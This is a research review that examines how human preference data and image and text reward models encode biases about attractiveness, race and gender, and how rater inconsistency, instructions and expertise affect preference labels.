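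The LAION-Aesthetics predictor is a weaker control because it reflects human taste. In *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment*, Taylor, Agnew and colleagues (2026) traced its training data to scores from 1 to 10 that people gave to images, mostly on a photography contest site, and found that its creator made design choices based on his own taste. Training on what people like therefore doesn't always produce a strong link with attractive faces. One possible reason is that the contest's members voted on how well a photograph suited a theme, such as skies, instead of choosing between two faces.

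ImageReward's correlation of 0.30 may be no higher than the LAION predictor's. Mannering and colleagues suggest that ImageReward's correlation is low because of the instructions its raters received. PickScore's data came from people who clicked on the image they personally preferred, and the guidance in *Human Preference Score v2* (2023), the project behind HPSv2.1, asked for rankings based on "universal and personal aesthetic appeal". ImageReward's raters scored each image on its match with the prompt, its fidelity and its harmlessness before ranking the images, as Xu, Liu and colleagues describe in *ImageReward* (2023).

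The explanation is plausible and fits the wording effect in the ranking experiment. But ImageReward differs from the other models in more than its instructions. Its raters had training, and inspectors checked their work. It also builds on the BLIP model instead of CLIP. Xu and colleagues trained a CLIP version on the same data, so scoring the edited faces with that version would show how much the underlying model matters.

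### Whether the editing tool produced the link

Edited or generated pictures can give a misleading measure of a model's preferences about appearance. In *Fidelity Preference, Not Demographic Preference*, Xu (2026) made the torsos of generated people wider or narrower and had four models score the results. Both changes lowered the scores, but mainly because the editing distorted the picture. After Xu allowed for the distortion, the person's width had no significant effect on scores from three of the four models. In another test, the LAION predictor's scores seemed to depend strongly on skin tone for generated faces, but for real photographs the effect was 6.5 times smaller and in the opposite direction.

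Distortion would explain the link with attractiveness only if making a face plainer damaged the picture more than making it prettier did. That could happen, since the editing tool was trained on pictures of celebrities and may handle plain faces less well. The tool may also change other traits along with attractiveness, such as age or makeup.

Mannering and colleagues therefore repeated the test on unedited photographs. They used HPSv3 because it was the only preference model of the group whose training data included real photographs. Its scores correlated at 0.35 with both people's beauty ratings in one collection of faces and the "attractive" label in CelebA-HQ. If both measures are roughly normally distributed, the model would give the more attractive of two random faces from the first collection a higher score about 61% of the time.

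They also used LASSO, a type of regression that drops weak predictors as a penalty increases, to see which of the 40 CelebA-HQ features best predicted the scores. "Attractive" stayed in the model at a penalty two and a half times as large as the one that removed the next-best feature, "wearing hat". So the link doesn't depend on the editing tool, though it could still partly reflect lighting or other qualities of the photographs that the 40 labels don't cover.

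When the researchers replaced the generic caption with an AI-written description of each edited face, the correlations with attractiveness tended to shrink, and ImageReward's disappeared. A reward model may rely less on the face when the prompt is more detailed, much as graders seem to rely less on a photograph when the record is clear.

### Asking for an unattractive face

Some developers use a reward model to improve a picture as the generator makes it. One such method, ReNO, repeatedly adjusts the generator's random starting noise to raise the reward model's score. Mannering and colleagues applied ReNO to the prompt "a photo of an unattractive face", with HPSv2.1 as the reward model. HPSv2.1 also receives the prompt, so it should give lower scores to pictures that don't match.

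When the prompt asked for an unattractive face, the method made the faces more attractive. A model trained on people's judgments of photographs scored attractiveness from 0 to 1. Before the adjustments, the generator PixArt-α followed the prompt well, and its faces averaged 0.15. After 20 adjustments they averaged 0.87. Faces from another generator, SDXL-Turbo, rose from 0.49 to 0.69. In a smaller test with 50 adjustments, PixArt-α's faces ended up very attractive whether the prompt asked for an attractive face, an unattractive one or just a face.

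Training two generators on reward scores had a similar effect. Over three rounds, the faces they produced became more attractive, younger and more often female. Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues (2026) likewise found in *Bias at the End of the Score* that ReNO can change the apparent race and gender of the people in a picture.

This experiment is stronger causal evidence than the correlations, because the researchers changed only how much the reward score influenced the picture. But it doesn't show that HPSv2.1 responds to attractiveness alone. ReNO might raise the score by smoothing skin or brightening the light, which could make the face more attractive as a side effect.

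The raters may have ranked the more beautiful image above the one that better matched the prompt because they were following instructions. *Human Preference Score v2* told annotators to prefer the image with better aesthetic appeal and fidelity, even if the other matched the prompt better. A model trained on those rankings would learn to rank a beautiful picture above an accurate one, as happened here.

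The problem extends beyond faces. In *Position*, Guo, Qian and colleagues (2025) wrote prompts that deliberately asked for ugly images, with features such as bad lighting or distorted objects. In one example, the preference model HPSv3 gave 0.17 to a picture that followed the prompt and 11.56 to a conventionally attractive picture that didn't. It scored Edvard Munch's *The Scream* at 5.23, compared with around 10 to 15 for typical polished AI images. Guo and colleagues argue that such models override the individual user's preferences in favour of an average taste. Someone who wants an ordinary-looking character for a story would have the same difficulty as someone who wants an ugly painting.

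### Correcting the scores

Mannering and colleagues also tried to remove the link after training. Their correction adjusts each score, S, according to the predicted attractiveness of the face, A:

corrected score = S + β₀A + β₁

Here β₀ and β₁ are constants fitted to a sample of images. If a model gives attractive faces higher scores, β₀ will be negative, so the correction subtracts more from the scores of more attractive faces. The fitting process balances keeping the corrected scores close to the originals against minimizing the mutual information between the corrected scores and attractiveness. Mutual information is zero when knowing how attractive a face is does not help predict its score.

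They used 10,000 faces from each of five generators, 1,000 to fit the constants and the other 9,000 to test the method. For HPSv3 scores of faces from Stable Diffusion 3.5, the correction reduced the correlation with attractiveness from 0.33 to 0.09. By the same conversion as before, the more attractive of two random faces would score higher about 53% of the time, down from about 61%. Across all combinations of generator and reward model, the correlations ranged from 0.07 to 0.35 before the correction and never exceeded 0.11 after it.

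The uncorrected figures are much lower than the 0.49 to 0.68 that the same four reward models had in the editing experiment. These faces differed in many ways at once, and each reward model was given the full prompt, as it would be in normal use. For faces from FLUX.2, a fairly recent generator, the correlations were only 0.07 to 0.19. The editing experiment is good for detecting a bias, but it exaggerates how much attractiveness affects a typical score.

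However, the correction can remove only the attractiveness that its predictor detects. The predictor was trained on two collections of real photographs, and it matched people's labels on 81% of test images in one of them. Alvero and colleagues tried three other automated measures, two of them trained on data from the same collections, and these correlated with human ratings of the faces at only 0.48 to 0.61. Faces from three recent commercial generators scored no higher than photographs on these measures, although human raters found them more attractive. A correction based on a similar predictor might miss much of the attractiveness of the newest generators' faces, so the low correlations for FLUX.2 could be underestimates.

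The correction may also remove real differences in quality from the scores. If a generator's clumsier pictures contain plainer faces, part of the link between attractiveness and score reflects quality, and subtracting it would score the clumsy pictures too high. The researchers also say that scores should still depend on attractiveness when the prompt asks for it, so a company would need to detect those prompts and leave their scores uncorrected.

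### Taste for a face or a belief about ability

None of these results show that raters thought attractive people were more competent. Participants believed an AI model had made every picture, and nobody rated the competence of the model or of the person shown.

The simplest explanation is that people like looking at attractive faces, which easily accounts for the aesthetic rankings. The fidelity rankings are harder to explain by taste alone, because raters were not asked which picture they liked. But the instruction said "fidelity/quality", and raters could reasonably think that a picture of a beautiful face has more quality. Asking them to count visible defects would be a better test. If they still counted fewer defects in pictures of attractive faces, their liking for the face would be changing what they saw in the picture, which is a halo effect in the strong sense.

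Alvero and colleagues measured a judgment closer to competence. They asked 570 US adults to evaluate candidates for a customer service job who had the same written qualifications but different pictures. Some participants saw ordinary photographs, with an average attractiveness of 2.99 out of 7, and others saw AI-generated faces chosen for their looks, with an average of 5.75.

That gap is larger than the one in the simulated leaderboard, yet it raised hireability by only 0.16 points and trustworthiness by 0.13. The share of candidates participants would interview did not differ significantly (84.8% against 82.5%). If individual hireability ratings had a standard deviation of about one point, which is a guess, a candidate with an attractive face would outscore an equally qualified candidate with a less attractive face about 55% of the time. In the leaderboard simulation, the attractive faces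 won 67% of the time. The tasks differ too much for an exact comparison, but the contrast is consistent with raters ranking the pictures mostly by taste.

In the same experiment, all participants also evaluated the same 12 candidates with real photographs, mixed in with the others. Participants who had been looking at attractive AI faces rated these 12 about 0.15 points lower on hireability than participants who saw only ordinary photographs, and would interview 72.5% of them, compared with 77.4%. A preference rater who spends all day comparing polished AI faces might similarly become harsher on pictures of ordinary people, even when the prompt asked for an ordinary person.

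## Race and gender in image preference data and the reward models trained on it

People in generated pictures also have an apparent race and gender, so a rater who chooses between two pictures is often choosing between people who differ in one or both. If raters favor men or white people, a reward model trained on their choices could learn that preference.

In *From Preferences to Prejudice*, Cai, Qiu and colleagues (2025) looked for racial and gender leanings in two public datasets, HPDv2 and Pick-a-Pic, which were used to train the reward models HPSv2.0 and PickScore respectively. They then tested the reward models and used them to tune a video generator.

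### Men in one dataset, women in the other

Cai and colleagues started with 42 verbs, such as "bake", "fish" and "pray", that earlier research had linked to particular genders or ethnic groups. AI models picked out captions with these verbs and labelled the apparent gender and ethnicity of the people in the images. This gave 28,783 comparisons from HPDv2 and 14,958 from Pick-a-Pic. To measure gender preference, the researchers used only pairs in which one image showed a man and the other a woman.

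In HPDv2, raters chose men more often for 18 of the 26 verbs with usable pairs. In Pick-a-Pic, raters chose women more often for 11 of the 18 verbs with usable pairs. Cai and colleagues describe the first result as a consistent preference for men and the second as a relative preference for women.

The counts are too small to support this. If raters had no overall leaning, each verb would be equally likely to favor men or women. A split at least as uneven as 18 to 8 would then happen by chance about 8% of the time, and one at least as uneven as 11 to 7 about 48% of the time. So HPDv2 gives a weak hint of a preference for men, and Pick-a-Pic gives essentially no evidence of a preference for women. The difference between the two datasets could also be due to chance (p ≈ 0.07).

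Counting verbs also ignores how strong each preference was. A verb counts the same whether raters chose the man 51% or 90% of the time.

The captions are another problem. Cai and colleagues say that the raters picked the image that best matched the caption, so a rater who chose a man when the caption asked for a man fishing was following the instructions. Only captions that don't specify a gender can reveal a gender preference, and the description of the count doesn't mention excluding the others.

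### What share of the images showed white people

White people appeared in 43% of the preferred images in HPDv2 and 40% of those in Pick-a-Pic, more than any other group. Cai and colleagues call this a strong preference for white figures, but they don't compare these percentages with the share of white people in all the images that raters saw.

Without that comparison, the percentages don't measure raters' preferences. If 43% of the rejected images in HPDv2 also showed white people, the raters had no preference, but if 60% did, they tended to avoid images of white people.

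Image generators often produce mostly white faces. In *BAFIS*, Klassert, Ulges and Fu (2026) gave five generators English prompts about occupations, and the share of white faces ranged from 43% for DALL-E 3 to 91% for Playground v2.5. The preference datasets used other prompts and a different mix of generators, so these numbers can't serve as the missing baseline, but they do suggest that 43% is not unusual.

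A better test would use pairs with one white and one non-white person, as Cai and colleagues did for gender. Even that could mislead if the two images came from different generators. Klassert and colleagues also collected 459 comparisons in which website visitors voted separately on image quality. FLUX.1-dev, whose faces were 87% white, ranked first, while DALL-E 3 ranked last, about 300 Elo points behind. The researchers suspect that photorealism explains the gap. If they are right, a rater who cares only about photorealism would choose white people more often when comparing these two generators. Race didn't determine the ranking, since Playground v2.5 had the most white faces and came fourth.

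### What the reward models learned about gender and race

Cai and colleagues next tested three reward models built on CLIP, using CLIP itself as the baseline. The models were HPSv2.0, PickScore and HPSv2.1, which was trained on a later, unreleased version of HPDv2.

The researchers used FLUX to make 100 pictures for each description, such as "an East Asian woman baking cookies". Each model then scored the pictures against a caption that said "person" instead of "woman" or "man". The gender gap is the average score for pictures of men minus the average for pictures of women, measured in standard deviations.

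CLIP's average gap was −0.07, a very slight lean toward women, while HPSv2.0's was +0.60, a strong lean toward men. The average gaps for HPSv2.1 (−0.10) and PickScore (−0.12) did not differ significantly from CLIP's.

The HPSv2.0 result is much better evidence of a leaning toward men than the count of verbs. CLIP had no such leaning, so it must have come from the later training. FLUX is also unlikely to have just drawn women badly, because HPSv2.1 and PickScore scored the same pictures and showed no preference for men. But the result doesn't show that raters favoured men. HPDv2 may have contained better pictures of men, in which case training on the choices of raters who cared only about quality would have produced the same leaning.

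For race, the researchers converted each model's scores for seven ethnic groups into shares totaling 100%, so a neutral model would give each group about 14.3%. The share for white people was 16.1% with CLIP, 15.0% with PickScore, 12.4% with HPSv2.1 and 10.1% with HPSv2.0. The drop from CLIP was significant for both HPS models.

This is the opposite of what we would expect if raters had strongly preferred white figures. Cai and colleagues conclude that reward models inherit and amplify the biases in the datasets, but their measurements on race suggest the opposite. The simplest explanation is that the 43% mostly reflects which pictures the raters saw.

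### From the reward model to a video generator

Cai and colleagues then tuned one video generator with each reward model. They used it to generate videos of a person doing each activity, and AI models labelled the person's gender and ethnicity. These labels correlated with human labels at 0.89 for gender and 0.73 for ethnicity.

| Reward model | Gender gap in its scores | Videos showing men | Videos showing white people |
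|---|---|---|---|
| None (CLIP's scores, untuned generator) | −0.07 | 90% | 89% |
| HPSv2.0 | +0.60 | 96% | 87% |
| HPSv2.1 | −0.10 | 61% | 93% |
| PickScore | −0.12 | 69% | 88% |

The last column differs from the paper's account, which reports large reductions in white overrepresentation with both HPS models. Cai and colleagues give each group's share minus an equal share, which they define as one seventh. Their figure of −0.43 for Middle Eastern people with HPSv2.1 is impossible under this definition, because the lowest possible value is about −0.14. The figures are consistent if the equal share is based only on the groups that appeared in the videos. Only two groups appeared after tuning with HPSv2.1, so the equal share would be one half and white people would make up 93% of the videos. On this reading, tuning hardly changed the share of white people.

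HPSv2.0 favoured men and increased the share of men in images from a generator that already produced mostly men, as Cai and colleagues' account predicts. HPSv2.1 and PickScore are harder to explain, because they barely favoured women yet greatly reduced the share of men.

Optimisation can turn a small gap in reward into a large change in output, so this is possible. But tuning might also have made the generator draw men less often for some unrelated reason. Tuning the same generator with CLIP would help distinguish these explanations, since CLIP's gender gap is almost the same as HPSv2.1's.

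Another video model, T2V-Turbo, was also trained with HPSv2.1, along with two other models, and the share of men rose from 88% to 92%. This is a further reason for caution, because the same reward model can accompany opposite shifts, depending on the generator and the rest of the training.

### Preference data with a deliberate bias

Cai and colleagues also created preference data with a known bias. They made 2.94 million pairs of FLUX pictures, each matching a picture of a man with one of a woman of the same ethnicity doing the same thing. In one version of the data they always marked the man's picture as preferred, and in the other they always marked the woman's. They added about 540,000 pairs without faces from HPDv2, then trained a reward model from CLIP on each version.

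The first reward model had a gender gap of +1.53, and tuning the video generator with it produced videos that showed men 98% of the time. With the second model, which had a gap of −0.74, the figure was 65%.

This is the clearest demonstration that preference labels alone can bias a reward model, because only the labels changed while the gendered pictures and the pretrained model stayed the same. But no human rater chose those labels. They followed a rule that one gender always wins, which is far more extreme than any plausible human preference, so the experiment doesn't show how biased real ratings are.

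Cai and colleagues also didn't test balanced data, because they expected a neutral reward model to leave the generator's bias toward men in place. They suggest that developers could look for a mixture of the two datasets that produces balanced videos, which seems reasonable but might take some trial and error. The size of a reward model's bias is evidently a poor guide to its effect on a generator. The reward model that always favoured women still left men in 65% of videos, while HPSv2.1, with a much smaller bias, left them in 61%.

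### Matched pictures and words such as "competent"

Abdel Magid and colleagues tested reward models on sets of pictures that differed mainly in the person's race or gender. One collection contained artificial faces, and two showed people in work or everyday settings. Each model scored the pictures against captions such as "a photo of a competent person". The captions used words for competence ("intelligent", "skilled"), warmth ("friendly", "sincere") and negative traits ("dishonest", "passive").

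These captions can help distinguish a stereotype about ability from a general preference. A model that stereotypes white people as more competent should score pictures of them higher for "competent" and lower for words that mean the opposite. A model that just prefers pictures of white people should score them higher with both kinds of caption.

The reward models HPS and ImageReward generally ranked pictures of white people highest and pictures of Asian people lowest, even when the caption was negative. Describing this ranking as a belief about competence would therefore be misleading.

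VQAScore showed the pattern most like a social stereotype. It ranked pictures of white people highest for positive captions and significantly lower for negative ones. VQAScore measures how well a picture matches a caption. The score is the probability that a model that answers questions about images says "yes" when asked whether the picture shows what the caption describes. Its developers did not design it to predict human preferences, so preference raters probably had little influence on the scorer.

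Gender affected scores most when the caption named an occupation. On average, occupations accounted for about 27 of the 30 captions with the largest gender gaps. The models tended to give higher scores to the gender that makes up most of an occupation's US workforce. However, men also scored higher in a substantial number of mostly female occupations, while the reverse was less common.

This resembles the lack-of-fit pattern in hiring, but the models scored how well a picture matched a caption such as "a photo of a nurse". A model trained mostly on pictures of female nurses may give a woman a higher score without any judgment of who would be better at nursing. The effect was also weaker when the pictures included uniforms and workplaces, which give a model more information than a face alone.

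Abdel Magid and colleagues' result for HPS conflicts with Cai and colleagues' finding that the HPS models gave white people less than an equal share. The two teams used different pictures and captions, which may fully explain the conflict. Abdel Magid and colleagues acknowledge that their matched pictures also differed in details such as earrings, facial hair and background. Xu has shown that side effects of editing or generating a picture can look like a preference about the person in it, so neither ranking is well established until someone repeats the test with the other team's pictures.

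### Optimisation can change who is in the picture

Abdel Magid and colleagues also used ReNO, which adjusts a generator's starting noise to raise a reward score. They wanted to know whether a picture of, say, a Black female doctor would still show a Black woman after the adjustment.

The researchers first searched for starting noise that made the generator draw a person of a particular race and gender from a prompt that mentioned only the job and setting. They did this for 15 occupations, four racial groups and two genders, though the search didn't always succeed. They then raised the reward model's score for the image and used software to classify the person's race and gender before and after, by comparing each picture with photographs of real people who had stated their own.

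With either HPS or ImageReward, more than 80% of the pictures of Black people ended up classified as white. Across all non-white groups, the figure was 89% for HPS and 76% for ImageReward, while pictures of white people nearly always stayed classified as white.

One objection is that the generators tend to draw white people for these prompts, so almost any change to the carefully chosen starting noise might bring back that default. Abdel Magid and colleagues tested this by optimising to lower the score instead of raising it. Non-white people then mostly kept their classification, and with HPS and ImageReward some people from other groups were reclassified as Black. The reward therefore affected the direction of the change.

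The objection still holds to some extent. The reward partly measures how well an image matches the prompt, and these models may associate doctors with white people. CLIP, which was not trained on preference ratings, still turned 36% of non-white people white.

The preference data may not explain the whole gap between 89% for HPS and 36% for CLIP. The researchers used ReNO's default settings, which give each scorer a different weight, so the optimisation may have been stronger with HPS. A fair comparison would stop each run after the same amount of visible change. The classifier could also have mistaken brighter lighting for a change of race. The researchers rejected skin tone as a measure for that reason, but their replacement may have the same problem.

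The direction of gender changes depended on the reward model. ImageReward turned more than 39% of women into men, and CLIP more than 26%. In *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards*, optimising 300 faces with HPSv2.1 turned 61 men into women and three women into men. In the same paper, tuning another generator with PickScore often turned non-white faces white.

Abdel Magid and colleagues found that optimising with PickScore also raised the share of pictures that software flagged as sexual, by an average of 19 percentage points for women and 7 for men, even with prompts about someone holding a book or eating a pizza. This looks more like a taste for certain pictures than a belief about ability. Pick-a-Pic's raters chose by personal preference, so some of them may have taught the reward model this taste.

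### Raters, pictures or the pretrained model

When a reward model scores images of white people or men higher, the bias could have come from at least three places. The raters may have preferred white people or men. The pictures of them may have been better or more common in the data. Or the pretrained model may have had the bias before it was trained on the ratings.

The most direct way to check whether a reward model's bias comes from the pretrained model it was built on is to compare the two. Cai and colleagues compared HPSv2.0 with CLIP and showed that HPSv2.0's bias toward men came from later training. Abdel Magid and colleagues found that CLIP generally ranked Black people last, so a reward model built on CLIP might have some racial bias from the start. The same kind of control helped separate the link with attractiveness from CLIP's own tendencies.

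Another approach is to train different pretrained models on the same ratings. If the resulting reward models disagree, the ratings can't explain the difference. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) did this for text in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*. They had each reward model score every word in its vocabulary as an answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?"

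Reward models built on Meta's Llama ranked words about agency, such as "success" and "skills", relatively higher, while those built on Google's Gemma favoured words about communion, such as "love" and "friends". Agency and communion are close to competence and warmth. Across ten leading reward models, the two families differed by about 0.4 standard deviations, and the same difference appeared in the pretrained models.

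Christian and colleagues then trained their own Llama and Gemma reward models with identical data and settings. With about 77,000 comparisons, the gap narrowed early in training but stopped shrinking well before it closed. In a separate series of runs, removing most of the gap took roughly 100,000 comparisons. A third family, Qwen, still differed from the other two after that many. Two reward models from another team still had a large gap between them after more than 630,000 comparisons, perhaps because their training method deliberately preserved more of the original model.

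These experiments show that a reward model's preferences can differ from its raters' even when ratings are plentiful. They concern the values of text models, however, so they don't show that image reward models inherit racial or gender bias. How much of a bias comes from the preference data may also depend on the bias, since Kumar and colleagues' results for statements such as "I am a woman" pointed mainly to that data.

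It is hard to separate raters' biases from biases in the pictures, because a preference dataset records choices only among the pictures on offer. Developers influence that selection when they filter a generator's training images. Some used the LAION-Aesthetics predictor to filter the images that trained Stable Diffusion, a widely used generator. Taylor and colleagues found that at a common cutoff the predictor was more likely to keep images whose captions mentioned women and more likely to discard those whose captions mentioned men or LGBTQ+ people. A generator trained on the remaining images may draw some groups more often, or better, than others. If raters choose the best-drawn picture, their choices would look like a preference for the groups the generator draws better.

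The best way to isolate the raters' influence would be to show them the matched pictures that Abdel Magid and colleagues gave to the reward models, with captions that don't specify race or gender and an option to declare a tie. Other people could rate the pictures for visible defects so that researchers could allow for differences in quality. If the raters chose evenly between demographic groups, but a reward model trained on ordinary preference data still favoured one, the cause would have to be the pictures in that data or the pretrained model. If the raters favoured the same group as the reward model, their preferences would be a likely source of its bias. Asking them separately how competent each person looked would help show whether a stereotype about ability was involved.

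## Preference raters' experience, instructions and consistency

In hiring and grading, appearance and identity seemed to matter less when evaluators could judge the work directly or had committed to criteria beforehand. AI companies could give their preference raters both advantages. How much these help depends partly on how sure raters already are of their judgments, because a rater who is sure that one response is better has little reason to rely on a face or a dialect.

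### Raters who defended a choice they had not made

In a 2005 experiment, Petter Johansson and colleagues asked people to choose the more attractive of two faces, then secretly handed them the other photograph and asked them to explain their choice. People noticed only 13% of the swaps at the time, a failure psychologists call choice blindness.

In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) tried the same trick with AI responses. Fifty people recruited online each compared 20 pairs of responses from Anthropic's preference data. After half of the choices, the rater had to explain the decision on a page that was supposed to show only the chosen response. Four of these pages instead showed the rejected response, under a heading that said the rater had selected it.

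Raters objected to 18 of the 200 swaps (9%), and 39 of the 50 raters never objected. Some of those 39 described the swap in a questionnaire afterwards, so they may have noticed something odd without mentioning it at the time.

The explanations make the result less dramatic. Only 42 of the 200 (21%) praised something in the rejected response. Another 69 matched the response the rater had actually chosen, which suggests that some raters wrote from memory without rereading the page. A further 71, such as "Good response. I like it", were too vague to fit either response in particular.

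The 91% is also not an error rate for preference data, because Wu made the swaps after the raters had chosen, and ordinary labelling systems don't swap anything. Many of the pairs may have been close in quality, since the raters agreed with the dataset's original labels only 56% of the time. A swap between two mediocre answers is easier to overlook than one between a good answer and a bad one.

Some raters in the experiment gave sensible reasons for a choice they hadn't made, which is another reason to distrust raters' written explanations. A company that reads these explanations to look for stereotypes will probably miss most of the stereotypes.

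### What wrong labels do to a reward model

Wu also trained two small reward models on Anthropic's data after randomly reversing some of the labels. The reversed labels were simulated errors, not labels from the choice-blindness experiment.

Reversing 30% of the labels lowered the smaller model's accuracy by only 4.5 percentage points. The average gap between its scores for preferred and rejected responses shrank much faster. Reversing about 16% of the labels halved that gap in the smaller model, while halving it in the larger model required reversing about 33%. A developer who checked only accuracy could therefore overlook a lot of damage.

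Simple arithmetic gives a similar answer. If raters prefer a response with probability p and a share s of the labels are reversed, the recorded win rate is

p′ = p(1 − s) + (1 − p)s

so its distance from 50% shrinks by a factor of 1 − 2s. With a quarter of the labels reversed, the distance halves, and a 60% win rate becomes 55%.

Random errors shrink the effect of an appearance cue in the same way. A cue that would have moved an even split to 55–45 now moves it only to 52.5–47.5. They weaken the effects of quality and of the cue equally, so the cue doesn't become more important relative to quality.

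Errors concentrated in close calls may be worse. Wu reversed the 30% of labels where the reward model's scores for the two responses differed least, and the smaller model's choices then differed from an uncorrupted model's on 40% of test pairs. Reversing the 30% with the largest differences changed the result on only 23%. This is a little surprising, since reversing the clearest choices might seem more harmful. The finding also comes from two models much smaller than those companies use. But a cue is also most likely to decide the choice when the call is close.

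### The same rater on another day

Asking for a judgment twice is a more direct way to find out how firm it is. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) did this with ten people, who compared pairs of answers to their own past questions. Three days later, they judged 75 of these comparisons again without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same response as before 68% of the time.

Choices that raters had first called "much better" held up 74% of the time, compared with 59% for "slightly better". Stronger preferences would be expected to hold up more often, but with so few comparisons the difference could be chance. The researchers had also picked pairs in which only one response used the person's stored memories, so the result may not apply to ordinary comparisons.

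Raters also often disagree with each other. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026) examined three benchmarks and found that more than a third of the items lacked high consensus among human raters on every criterion it studied.

### Filtering out inconsistent raters

If a company drops unreliable raters, the results can change a lot, as Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) show in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*. They used PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people rated how harmful various prompts were from 0 to 100, and looked for cases where the same person had rated two prompts with nearly the same meaning.

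One rater gave a score of 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to an equivalent request worded differently. Across all the equivalent pairs, about 17% of the ratings differed by more than 30 points. In another dataset, someone rated the same reply to "Hello" as 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions.

The more consistent half of the PluriHarms raters gave harm scores about 13 points higher than the less consistent half. For 18.6% of prompts, removing the highly inconsistent raters flipped the majority verdict on whether the prompt was harmful.

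Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistency is not just random noise, because it goes with more lenient ratings. The limits of the scale might also explain this link, since someone who rates almost every dangerous prompt near 100 has less room to be inconsistent than someone who uses the middle of the scale. If so, filtering by consistency would keep the harshest raters, who aren't necessarily the most thoughtful. The paper leaves open whether filtering improves a reward model.

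Filtering out inconsistent raters is even less promising as a way to reduce stereotyping, because a rater who always marks down African American English is consistent and would pass the consistency test. Companies also can't easily identify inconsistent raters in advance, since demographic, ideological and psychological traits explained little or none of the variation in consistency.

### How an irrelevant cue could decide a close call

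None of these studies added a face, a name or a dialect to the responses, so the idea that such cues have a larger effect on weakly held judgments is an inference.

A rater with no clear preference still has to pick a response. Ghafouri and colleagues draw on decades of research suggesting that people often construct preferences on the spot from whatever is salient. An attractive portrait accompanying one response would be salient, so it could influence the rater's choice. This would be an example of the weak halo effect.

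A rough calculation shows how much a cue might shift ratings. If some judgments are completely firm and the rest are coin flips, which come out the same way half the time, the 68% agreement in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* would mean that 36% of judgments were firm and 64% were coin flips. If the response favored by a cue won 58% of the coin flips instead of 50%, an even split would become about 55–45. The true share of coin flips was probably lower, because raters could also switch to "about the same" the second time, and few real judgments are entirely firm or entirely random.

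Guesses swayed by a cue are worse than random errors. Random errors weaken the effects of both quality and the cue, but swayed guesses give the cue more influence in the same judgments where quality has lost it.

The hiring and grading experiments give mixed support for this inference. Uncertainty probably lets a cue affect a rating only if the rater already associates the cue with something good or bad.

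### Whether experienced raters judge differently

In hiring, professional experience was associated with slightly less appearance bias at best. There is less evidence on people who rate AI outputs, and most of it concerns their judgments in general rather than appearance bias.

In *Exploring Human Perceptions of AI Responses*, Candello, Azmat and colleagues (2025) asked 57 employees of one multinational company to compare harmful or biased AI responses with versions that another model had rewritten to remove the harm. The employees chose the rewritten version 67% of the time. Neither AI experience nor data-labelling experience had a statistically significant effect on this overall preference.

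People without labelling experience were less likely to choose the rewritten response on one criterion, relevance (p = 0.04). But the researchers tested several characteristics on each of four criteria, so one result like this could easily be due to chance.

The study found no significant effect of labelling experience, but only six participants had any, so the result doesn't show that experience doesn't matter. Even that number is uncertain. Each participant gave 12 responses, so six people should have given 72, but the paper's table attributes 420 to the experienced group.

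*Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) uses a much larger dataset of 10,461 comparisons, each judged by two crowd workers and two experts who had passed a screening. To avoid resolving disagreements within a group, Jha looked at the 2,885 comparisons where the two crowd workers agreed with each other and so did the two experts. The groups reached different verdicts on 23.6% of these. In most of those cases one group called a tie, but on 9.2% of the 2,885 comparisons they chose opposite winners.

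These differences mostly cancelled out in the overall results, and both groups ranked the six models in the same order. Switching groups typically moved a model's win rate by about two percentage points. Jha estimates that a shift of this size would change the order of a ten-model leaderboard 86% of the time if the models were evenly spaced. Averaging protects a reward model less, because it learns from the individual labels.

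Across the whole dataset, the two experts disagreed with each other on half of the comparisons, so the experts were not necessarily right whenever the groups differed. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) also found disagreement among experts when three of them compared each pair of long research reports. Any two of them agreed 71% of the time, and they agreed more about law and science than about the arts or daily life.

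Experts seem more reliable on some tasks. In *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025), experts and crowd workers judged replies to people describing their troubles. In 48% of the conversations where the typical expert thought a reply was dismissive, at least one crowd worker thought it validated the person's feelings or showed understanding. No two experts disagreed in that way. The 48% depends on how many crowd workers judged each conversation, because a larger group is more likely to include an unusual opinion.

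None of these comparisons tested whether experts are less swayed by a face or a dialect than non-experts. If they are, the reason may be their knowledge of the subject rather than their experience as raters. A tax lawyer can check whether a tax answer is right instead of guessing from the assistant's portrait, but might have no advantage when rating a poem.

### Separate scores or a choice between two

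Companies usually ask people to choose between responses because they expect comparing to be easier than scoring. Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, tested this with 33 raters from a graduate computer science course. The raters scored individual responses from 1 to 5 and, at a different time, chose between the same responses in pairs. Two raters judged each of the 720 pairs.

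Agreement among raters was about the same in both formats. Kappa was 0.38 for preferences worked out from the separate scores and 0.40 for direct choices, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

However, when Dsouza and Kovatchev compared each person's choices with that person's own scores, the two formats gave the same result (A, B or no preference) only 60% of the time. The pairs that raters disagreed on most in one format were mostly not the ones they disagreed on most in the other.

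The two formats may measure different things. Part of the mismatch is probably ordinary inconsistency, which can't be measured here because the raters never repeated the same format. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, raters changed their minds on about a third of comparisons even when the format stayed the same.

The instructions were also deliberately vague, leaving each rater to interpret "quality". This resembles Quinn's grade-level scale, which left room for bias. Raters who define quality for themselves can also change their definition from one day to the next. Clearer wording might reduce both bias and inconsistency, and raters who ranked faces did show somewhat less attractiveness bias when asked about fidelity instead of aesthetic preference.

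The study included no appearance or identity cue, so it can't show which format is fairer. But it removes one common argument for paired choices, that raters agree more when making them.

### Confident wording and factual errors

The best evidence that style can affect a rater's judgment of accuracy comes from Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2024). In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, they gave language models a hidden instruction to answer either assertively, as if they were very knowledgeable, or cautiously, as if they didn't know the topic. Crowd workers then marked whether each response contained particular kinds of error.

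The instruction could have changed how many mistakes the models made, so the researchers carefully checked a subset of responses themselves. Crowd workers reported fewer factual errors than the researchers did, by about 5 percentage points for cautious responses, 16 for ordinary ones and 22 for assertive ones. The models are now obsolete, but there is no obvious reason to think people have become better at resisting a confident tone.

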